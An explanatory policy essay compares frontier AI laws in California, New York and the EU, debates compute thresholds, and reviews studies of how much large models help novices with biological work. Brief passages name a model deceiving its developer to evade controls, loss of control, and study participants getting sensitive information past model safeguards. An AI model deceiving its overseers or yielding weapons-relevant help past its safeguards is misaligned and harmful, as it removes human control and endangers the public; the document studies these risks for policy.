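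SB 1047's version of the exception applied to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from any source except a covered model. Information from a free chatbot below the threshold would therefore have counted as public, and as small chatbots improved, developers of large ones would have been responsible for fewer harms. SB 53 avoids this by excluding every foundation model as a source. But it drops the "ordinary person" test, so an obscure paper that only a specialist could find may count as public.

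SB 53 also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York and Illinois copied all three exceptions.

The list of incidents that developers must report is narrower still. Under SB 53, theft of a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights, the developer has no duty to report the theft under this clause until someone gets hurt. Loss of control of a model also counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even before anyone is harmed, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The whistleblower chapter, in the California Legislature's *Labor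 Code section 1107*, also counts weight theft that damages property. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report theft and loss of control even if no one is injured.

### Europe's systemic risks

The EU AI Act has no casualty or dollar figure. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can follow to show compliance, names four risks that signatories must always assess:

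- help with CBRN attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the deliberate distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers

The EU's cyber category includes making attacks easier for malicious people, so it covers the hospital attack that SB 53 misses. CSIS also lists violations of rights among the societal harms that the EU adds. The Act's definition of a serious incident is much wider than California's, since one person's death can be enough.

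The European approach leaves developers less certain where their duties stop. California sets numerical thresholds, so developers know what size of disaster to plan for, though they still have to estimate whether a future attack would hurt 40 people or 60.

### Two past attacks as tests

Neither the 1995 Tokyo sarin attack nor the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack involved a frontier model, but the definitions would cover attacks like these if the attackers had relied on one.

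On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. Twelve people died soon afterwards, and later deaths raised the toll to 14. About 5,500 people sought medical care. A widely cited medical count lists 17 critical cases, 37 severe cases and 984 moderate ones, the last mostly with eye symptoms. The 12 early deaths and the critical and severe cases total 66.

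That meets the threshold in SB 53 but not the one in the original RAISE Act, unless a court also treated some of the moderate cases as serious injuries. The attack would probably have counted as mass casualties under SB 1047, given the number of patients, but the text did not settle this. An attack that sent thousands of people to hospital is therefore close to the threshold in some of these laws.

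Whether the model counted as a cause would depend on what it did. Sarin is a chemical weapon, but Aum already had trained chemists and access to published chemistry. If the model had only repeated that literature, SB 53's exception would apply. If it had given the sect expert help in fixing its production failures, the developer's release of the model could have materially contributed to the attack. Under Anthropic's draft, the government apparently still could not ask a court to halt the model, because the weapon was chemical.

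NotPetya was malicious software that Russian military intelligence hid in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program in June 2017. It spread automatically through company networks around the world and disabled computers at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among others. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Part of this was lost business, which may not count as property damage under SB 53, but property damage equal to a tenth of the total would pass the law's threshold.

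Even if Russian officers had directed a frontier model to write NotPetya's code, SB 53 would not cover the attack. The officers planned the operation and chose how to release the malware. It then spread without human guidance, but SB 53's clause concerns the conduct of a frontier model, and NotPetya was a small self-copying program. SB 1047 might have applied, particularly because the attack closed Maersk's terminal at the Port of Los Angeles. The FRONTIER Act would apply if a court accepted that NotPetya was a cyber weapon and that the model's help was not publicly available. SB 53 therefore covers a chemical attack with 66 deaths and serious injuries but not a human-directed cyberattack costing several billion dollars, a difference that is hard to justify by severity alone.

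### AI inside a weapon

In all of these examples, a model helps someone make or use a weapon. AI can also be part of the weapon itself, for example by recognising a target in a camera image and steering a drone towards it. The frontier laws barely cover this use.

The EU AI Act expressly excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public or private organisations. Its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, give two reasons: national security is each member state's responsibility, and international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force. The Act still covers systems sold for both civilian and military purposes. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public therefore keeps its duties if an army also buys access, while a company that makes only targeting software for armies has no duties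 under the Act.

SB 53 has no general military exclusion. Its exception for lawful federal activity excludes risks from lawful use by the US armed forces, but not from use by foreign armies or private groups. Most armed drones would not meet the law's other tests anyway. A drone carrying ordinary explosives is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and if a person chooses the target, the attack has human oversight. A soldier's lawful killing of an enemy fighter is not murder. One small drone usually does not kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and separate strikes do not count as a single incident, however many there are.

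The model inside the drone is also far too small and narrow to be a frontier model. A compact program for detecting objects needs roughly 10 billion operations to process one image. Training takes about three times as many operations per image, for the same reason that it does in language models. Training on 100 million images would therefore take:

3 × (10 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 3 × 10^18 FLOP

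The program's training compute is about one 30-millionth of the American threshold. A single A100 chip at peak speed could do the training in less than three hours. The program also has only one task, so it would not be a foundation model under SB 53 even with far more training.

Such programs are already useful in war. Ukrainian forces use drones for which an operator selects the target and software steers the last stretch of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. With some changes, software that can recognise and follow a vehicle can also search for one without an operator.

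### The rules for autonomous weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is an internal policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This definition does not depend on the size of the AI model.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with realistic testing and a legal review. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles, are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approval requirement if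 there is an urgent military need. The department can change the directive on its own but must inform Congress within 30 days.

Governments negotiate over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Formal expert talks began in 2017. Since 2023 the expert group has had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Many governments support going further. In late 2025 more than 150 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while the United States and Russia voted against it.

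The group's mandate led up to a review conference of the treaty's members, scheduled for November 2026. A new protocol takes effect six months after 20 states consent to it, so one adopted at that conference could not be in force by the end of 2026. Until there is a specific agreement, armies using autonomous weapons must follow the general law of war, which requires them to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Each country's criminal, weapons and aviation laws mainly determine whether a private group may build an armed drone.

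## Why start with the largest models, and what do critics answer?

A drone's targeting program can kill people and takes almost no training compute, so a law that starts at 10^26 FLOP cannot cover every dangerous AI system. Supporters of compute thresholds accept this. They claim only that the largest general-purpose models are the right place to start looking for catastrophic dangers. Their argument has five premises:

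1. A model's general ability rises with its training compute.
2. New dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first in the largest models.
3. Developers can estimate training compute before release, and outsiders can check it.
4. Few companies reach the threshold, and those companies can afford the duties.
5. A single harm could be so severe that governments should act before they have proof.

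The fullest case comes from the paper by Heim and Koessler and from *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, by Matteo Pistillo and three co-authors. Heim co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent of each other. Pistillo and his co-authors also count AI companies among the early supporters. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested a capability or compute threshold as a starting point for governing very advanced AI, and Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today".

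### Compute, ability and danger

The first premise rests on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, as long as the developer balances model size against the amount of data. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%.

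A regulator can't tell from that figure alone what the model can do. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute predicts loss, loss predicts ability, and ability predicts risk. They consider compute a crude proxy because each of these predictions is imperfect.

On the second link, researchers have found tasks on which larger models did worse, although on some of these, performance improved again as models grew further. On other tasks, ability seems to jump. This may be partly due to scoring, because a test that gives credit only for exact answers can give a steadily improving model a zero until its answers are exactly right.

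The third link depends on the world outside the model, since risk varies with how many people want to cause harm, how much the same tools help defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack. Greater ability can also reduce some risks, because a better model makes fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler found no data showing whether this reduction outweighs the added danger from wider use.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, defends the second premise. It concerns "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but a future one might. The leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so a new ability should appear first in such models. The article proposes setting the threshold between the current and next generations of models and testing every model above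 it. If the tests find nothing dangerous, regulators raise the threshold and repeat the process.

This reasoning fits general-purpose language models, but it fits biological AI models less well because they can gain dangerous abilities from specialised data with far less compute. It also concerns only where an ability appears first, so regulators can't use it to estimate how soon smaller models will catch up.

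### Measuring, checking and paying

Instead of measuring training compute, a regulator could count a model's users or test its abilities. Both measures are closer to the harm, but neither is available before training. A large training run costs so much that developers plan its compute carefully in advance. Heim and Koessler point out that knowing the compute beforehand allows precautions during training too, such as better protection against theft of the weights.

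Outsiders can in principle check the figure, because a cloud company that rents out chips can see how many a customer uses and for how long, without seeing the model's design or training data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives a reason to want such a check when it warns, citing experience in New York, that a law can fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them. But SB 53 places no duties on the companies that supply computing power, so in California the outside check remains mostly a possibility.

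Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade. A developer could make a model do badly on a particular test without weakening it much, but training with less compute, using the same methods, makes the model worse. This argument is weak close to the threshold. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 avoids the law while raising its loss by only about 0.5%. If its rivals train at 10^27, stopping there is a much bigger sacrifice, because its loss would be about 12% higher than theirs. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* records the worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff" of this kind, at both the compute threshold and the $500 million revenue line. The incentive to stay under these thresholds is stronger for companies in the middle of the field than for the leaders, which are the companies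 the second premise is about.

The fourth premise is that the covered companies are few and rich. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP. The true cost is higher, because these estimates leave out staff and failed experiments and assume a chip price that Heim and Koessler call optimistic. An analysis for the California State Assembly defended SB 1047 on the same grounds, concluding that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train.

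The premise weakens over time if the threshold stays fixed. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the AI-chip computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $19 million after four years. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26 FLOP. By late 2026, the leading models were at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), so a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute now reaches the American threshold.

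David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has made this his main criticism of Anthropic's draft bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his claim that the bill, which treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He argues that compliance costs favour established companies because they weigh more on small ones. He has a point about the threshold, which is a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models. But Anthropic's published framework also sets minimums for AI revenue or research spending. If the bill keeps those minimums, they will exempt most startups despite the low compute threshold.

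### Precaution and the limits of a filter

The last premise concerns proof. Suppose a law costs developers a total of $50 million a year, and the disaster it guards against would cost $100 billion. The law pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.05 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the case for precaution is hard to confirm or refute.

Taken alone, this arithmetic would justify rules against any disaster someone can imagine. Supporters therefore need some evidence that the danger is real, and policymakers face what scientists advising governments have called an "evidence dilemma": rules made early may turn out useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that evidence need not mean a past disaster, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict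 that it would cause great harm. It also says policymakers should focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond older technology such as search engines. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence for later laws.

Even if all five premises hold, they show only that compute should serve as a first filter. Heim and Koessler propose that the cruder a measure is, the less costly and easier to reverse the duties attached to it should be. They allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them if testing shows they were unnecessary. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise describes the threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny and needs a mechanism for updating it.

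Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration and only then studies the ecological risk in detail. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although smaller platforms can also cause harm.

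Under Heim and Koessler's rule, SB 53 uses a crude measure reasonably, because it mostly requires developers to publish and report information. SB 1047 is harder to defend because its shutdown requirement would have applied before any test had shown that a model was dangerous.

### Newsom's veto and the missing small models

Newsom accepted the case for precaution when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes him as writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he objected to the bill's choice of models, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. He added that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill took no account of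 whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

One practical reply is that regulators need some way to decide which models to examine. Transformer argues that dropping the threshold would mean running thousands of expensive tests on models that could not plausibly be dangerous, and that startups could afford this least. That is a good reason not to test every model, but a legislature could address Newsom's warning without doing so. It could add a second filter for one kind of small model, as Executive Order 14110 did when it set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

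Heim and Koessler concede that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, but say that other rules partly address these risks. How well this answers Newsom depends on which other rules exist. SB 53 requires almost nothing of a developer whose models all stay below the threshold.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Pistillo worked on his paper, defends thresholds in general by comparing them to speed limits. Choosing 65 miles per hour over 66 is arbitrary, but governments still set a limit. This comparison addresses complaints about where a threshold sits, but not Newsom's objection that models below it would go unregulated.

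Newsom has since changed his position considerably. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold as the bill he vetoed. According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Newsom recommended in late 2026 that the state be able to order the shutdown of a model in an emergency and that every major AI company be under continuous outside evaluation. Wiblin advocates the plan, which is not yet law. It would put the heaviest duties on the major companies, whose models Newsom once said drew too much of the attention.

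### Hooker and Ball on whether compute tracks risk

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who then led a laboratory at the AI company Cohere, disputed the first premise in a 2024 paper. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold may soon be obsolete. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. Within about a year, much smaller models outperformed it, including the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

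The gap is smaller when measured in compute. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama on about 15 trillion. By the "six" rule, training took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. Llama, the newer model, had about one twenty-second of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute. Llama still did better with less compute, which supports Hooker, but comparing parameter counts exaggerates her point.

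Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what a threshold is for. They agree that compute is a crude measure of risk, and cite her paper on this point, but disagree with her about whether it is good enough for a first look. Since the first look uses few public resources, the answer depends on how many dangerous models it misses. Counting efficient small models does not show this, because a small model that beats last year's large one at general tasks may still be harmless.

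Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, raised an economic objection in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. US law regulates banks by size, and banks generally want to grow, but every AI company wants to cut its compute costs, and a threshold gives it one more reason to do so. He points to a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with roughly one eighteenth of the parameters, and to the Japanese company Sakana AI, which merged existing open models into a better one with very little computation.

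Ball concludes that regulators have two bad options. If they keep raising the threshold as the leading models grow, the law covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon match those models' abilities with less compute. If they leave it at 10^26, cheaper chips eventually bring much of the industry under the law. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues that a fixed threshold will miss efficient new models and still cover older, inefficient ones.

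Heim and Koessler answer that efficiency improves gradually, so regulators have time to adjust, and that better methods are part of ordinary progress regardless of the law. The Transformer article argues instead that the threshold is there to catch an ability when it first appears, and deliberately leaves aside what to do once the ability spreads. Separating the two questions is reasonable, but it partly concedes Ball's argument. Early warning helps only if somebody can act on it before smaller developers catch up, and the duties in SB 53 do not apply to those developers.

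Ball would rely on existing law, voluntary technical standards and shared testing practices, but he accepted that reporting requirements at "frontier compute" levels could give policymakers some peace of mind. SB 53 consists largely of such requirements, so his objections apply mainly to heavier laws such as SB 1047.

### Harm that depends on use

Other critics think it is a mistake to focus on the largest models, because harm depends on what people do with a system. Their best example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used an automated risk model to choose benefit claims for closer checks, and the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments under rules that made little allowance for honest mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal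 in January 2021.

Nobody could have predicted this harm by looking at the model's training compute. A simple statistical program made the selections, and officials with power over poor families then caused the harm. Under SB 53, the program would not be a frontier model, and ruining a family's finances would not be a catastrophic risk.

Supporters of thresholds agree with nearly all of this. Heim and Koessler write that most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would deal with discrimination in education, hiring and public services through rules on those uses, and with copyright and privacy through rules for all general-purpose models. The EU AI Act takes this approach. It classes systems that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk, however small they are, and reserves the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. The reply is weaker for the United States, which has frontier laws but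 no federal equivalent of the EU's rules on use.

A related complaint is that talk of rare catastrophes takes attention away from harms that are already happening. The evidence on harm gives it some force. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* repeats a distinction from an international scientific assessment between two groups of risks:

- Evidence of harm is already clear for scams, fake intimate images, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations.
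- Evidence is growing but still unclear for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large effects on jobs.

The US frontier laws deal almost entirely with catastrophic risks. Their supporters say other laws can deal with present harms. In 2024, legislators in a large majority of US states introduced hundreds of AI bills. Colorado passed a law on algorithmic decisions, Utah required some chatbots to identify themselves, and California required watermarks in AI-generated content. So legislatures have not ignored present harms. But the focus on catastrophic risks may still have held back work on them, since nobody knows which bills would have passed if legislators had spent less time on SB 1047 and SB 53.

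### How the California Report changed SB 53

Newsom's working group received over 60 submissions on its draft. Commenters on compute thresholds ranged from those who called them necessary to those who wanted the group to reject them more strongly, but all acknowledged that the thresholds had significant flaws. In its final version of June 2025, the group sorted possible thresholds into four kinds and asked whether each fits the purpose of the law, how early a company can know the result, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

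| What the threshold measures | Examples | The working group's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Employees, revenue | Generally undesirable in a generic form |
| The cost of the model | Training compute, money spent | Should not be used alone; compute works best, if at all, as a first filter |
| The model itself | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Promising, but few tests are trustworthy enough yet |
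| The model's impact | Number of users, use in important decisions | Promising, but developers may lack the information |

The group distrusted tests of company size for two reasons. A small company can build an influential and risky model, as China's DeepSeek had shown, and even Anthropic and OpenAI are small by measures such as number of employees. A size test can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

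The group accepted the main advantages of compute that Heim and Koessler list, then gave five weaknesses. Different types of model use very different amounts of compute. Better methods keep lowering the amount needed. Compute doesn't measure how developers distribute a model or how people use it. Developers are shifting computation from training to running their models. Distillation and artificial training data also make the total hard to calculate. The group wanted any law to include a way to change the threshold and, if necessary, replace compute with another measure.

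SB 53 followed part of this advice. The July 2025 version of the bill defined a large developer only by whether it used more than 10^26 operations of compute, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It would have let the Attorney General rewrite that definition from 2027, taking into account simplicity, outside verification and whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it. These considerations closely match the working group's criteria. The Attorney General would also have had to alert the legislature if developers with fewer resources, or those well behind the leaders, might create substantial catastrophic risk.

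The committee then proposed a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups. Its September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), shows that the bill had narrowed further "to address opposition concerns". The revenue test had risen to $500 million. The bill no longer covered foundation models below the compute threshold, including smaller models from the large developers. The Attorney General could no longer change the definition, and the Department of Technology would instead advise the legislature each year.

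The final law uses compute roughly as the working group suggested, as a filter for disclosure duties. The revenue test goes partly against the group's advice. A supermarket chain experimenting with AI stays outside the law because it would also have to cross the compute threshold. But, as the group feared, a small company with a very capable frontier model is exempt from the framework and the risk assessments. The law is also less adaptable than the group wanted, because California's legislature has to pass a new law to change the criteria. In the EU, the Commission can look beyond compute to such things as test results or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to a risky model that the threshold misses.

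### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much certain cost to accept in order to avoid a small chance of disaster. The rest turns on five factual claims:

- **The largest models give attackers much more help than other sources do.** If a smaller model, a search engine or a textbook helps almost as much, the threshold selects models that add little danger.
- **Dangerous abilities appear in general-purpose models before they appear in specialised systems.** Newsom's objection succeeds wherever a small system gets there first.
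- **Smaller models take a long time to catch up.** Heim and Koessler expect gradual change, while Ball expects others to match the leaders quickly. The longer the delay, the more a warning is worth.
- **The companies above the threshold can easily afford the duties.** This was easier to believe when only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and it is less likely to hold at 10^25 without a separate test of company size.
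- **Other laws deal with the harms that the threshold leaves out.** Supporters lean on this claim whenever they describe compute as only a first filter, and it is much closer to being true in Europe than in the United States.

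## How much do large models help with biological and chemical weapons?

Biology is the field where researchers have most closely studied how much large models help, through one large laboratory trial and many computer-based tests. Models do very well on the tests, but in the trial they gave little help to beginners who had to do the laboratory work themselves.

### From a model's answers to a weapon

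Making and using a biological weapon involves planning the work, obtaining materials and equipment, carrying out the laboratory steps, finding out why some of them fail, and producing and releasing enough of the agent to cause harm. A language model can most plausibly help with planning and troubleshooting, because people can do these largely by reading and writing. It can describe a manual technique, but the user still has to master it and obtain the materials. It might also help people use other software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, warns that general-purpose models may reduce the expertise needed to operate biological AI models.

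Biological attacks are rare. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, people who want to carry one out seldom have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give the skill to people who until now have had only the motive. Early sceptics objected that models only repeat what a search engine can find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from AI, replies that getting an assembled answer is very different from searching for its pieces, probably without success. SB 53's exception for public information doesn't settle whether scattered pieces are "substantially similar" to the assembled answer, so a developer has to decide.

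### A trial with real laboratory work

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with minimal laboratory experience who worked there for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them and gave them access to the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous questions, were off.

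The participants worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, a gap of one person could easily be due to chance.

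Models did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the people who had them, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those who didn't. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps researchers tracked.

Because few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they designed after the trial. They estimate that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would complete a task with the internet alone, about 14 would complete it if they also had a model, and plausibly anywhere from 7 to 26.

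This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

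The trial also left out some of an attacker's work. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But they had only four hours of training in using a model and could not study outside the sessions, so a determined person might get more out of the same models. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, one of the funders, advised on the design but did not control it.

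As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, partly because such trials are expensive and slow. METR (2026), an evaluation group that employs one of the trial's senior authors, says that one such trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers now release new models every few months, so by the time the results are out, most people have stopped using the models tested.

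### Skill and materials as barriers

Sceptics see the trial as confirmation that laboratory work is the real obstacle. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that putting genetic material into cells is not enough to get a virus. When a delicate experiment fails, someone has to work out why, and nobody learns to do that from a textbook alone. People in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to do the work by hand. An attacker also needs materials, and some suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy considers chatbots' net effect on today's biological risk fairly limited, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's summary of a *New York Times* analysis.

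In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people gain only through practice, covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to run a whole protocol takes weeks to months and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They claim that the simplest forms of misuse require only the easier skills.

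Hong and colleagues' results only partly support this. More than half of the participants without models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But only nine of all 153 participants finished the core sequence in eight weeks. A person may learn each skill fairly quickly and still fail when they have to use several of them successfully in a row.

The other reply concerns the quality of the advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks with colleagues from the think tank RAND. They looked at a task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting work at the bench. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the model group requested the right materials but only 12 of them completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main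 problem. The notebooks showed that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials with the right method, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

Wrong advice from the models therefore probably explains some of the failures that sceptics attribute to inexperience. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The trial is therefore less reassuring about newer models, although this doesn't show that novices would now succeed. Most of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed, and those who chose wrongly might also have failed in the lab had they chosen correctly.

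Better laboratory skills would not lead directly to attacks either. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* considered a future repeat of the trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a human-caused outbreak becoming twice as likely, which suggests that they expect a lack of motive or materials, among other obstacles, to keep limiting attacks.

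### Tests at a computer

Novices gain much more from models on tasks that need no laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes two early studies that found little benefit. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet in planning a biological threat, and in a RAND exercise, models made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested newer models on eight sets of computer-based tasks, some of which gave participants up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). About nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite safeguards.

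Zhang's figure is an increase in correct answers, while Hong and colleagues' 1.42 is an increase in completed laboratory tasks, so the ratio between them would mean little. Still, the contrast fits the view that models help most with the parts of the work done on a computer.

The most widely used exam is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of more than 300 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. It asks for practical knowledge but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The Hindustan Times gives the following average scores:

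| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Leading virologists, each answering part of the test | 22% |
| Novices with the help of models | 28% |
| The latest models without a person | 55–61% |

Going by the last two rows, a novice could have doubled their score by copying the model's answers. Zhang found the same pattern across several tests. Novices evidently asked the wrong questions or didn't know which answers to trust. Hong and colleagues suspect this is one reason exam results overstate what beginners can do, since experts write the questions in expert vocabulary and include the details that matter. The pattern also means that novices could get more help from existing models by learning to use them better.

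SB 53 covers "expert-level" assistance with weapons, and models score well above expert level on this exam. A developer that wants to treat the risk as immaterial would have to rely on the difficulty of the laboratory work, but no trial of the current models supports that argument.

### The developers' own ratings

In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, and applied the safeguards its policy requires at that level. It did not have definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

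Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of its Mythos Preview model, describes CB-2 as the ability to help even well-funded expert teams create weapons that could do more damage than any past attack. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview did not meet CB-2 because it made experiments needlessly complicated and could not reliably tell workable plans from unworkable ones.

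Anthropic's later assessments reach the same result with varying confidence. In its June *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the company called the CB-2 decision much less clear than before and said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The concern about trained users has some basis in practice. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development.

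In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi quotes Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2, a model released in November. Expert teams used the model to write reports on a research scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing these reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written using the slightly older Opus 5.5. The model evidently saves experts a great deal of time, but no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so graders don't expect the plans to work. Thezvi agrees that the model is below the CB-2 threshold but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put it above that threshold.

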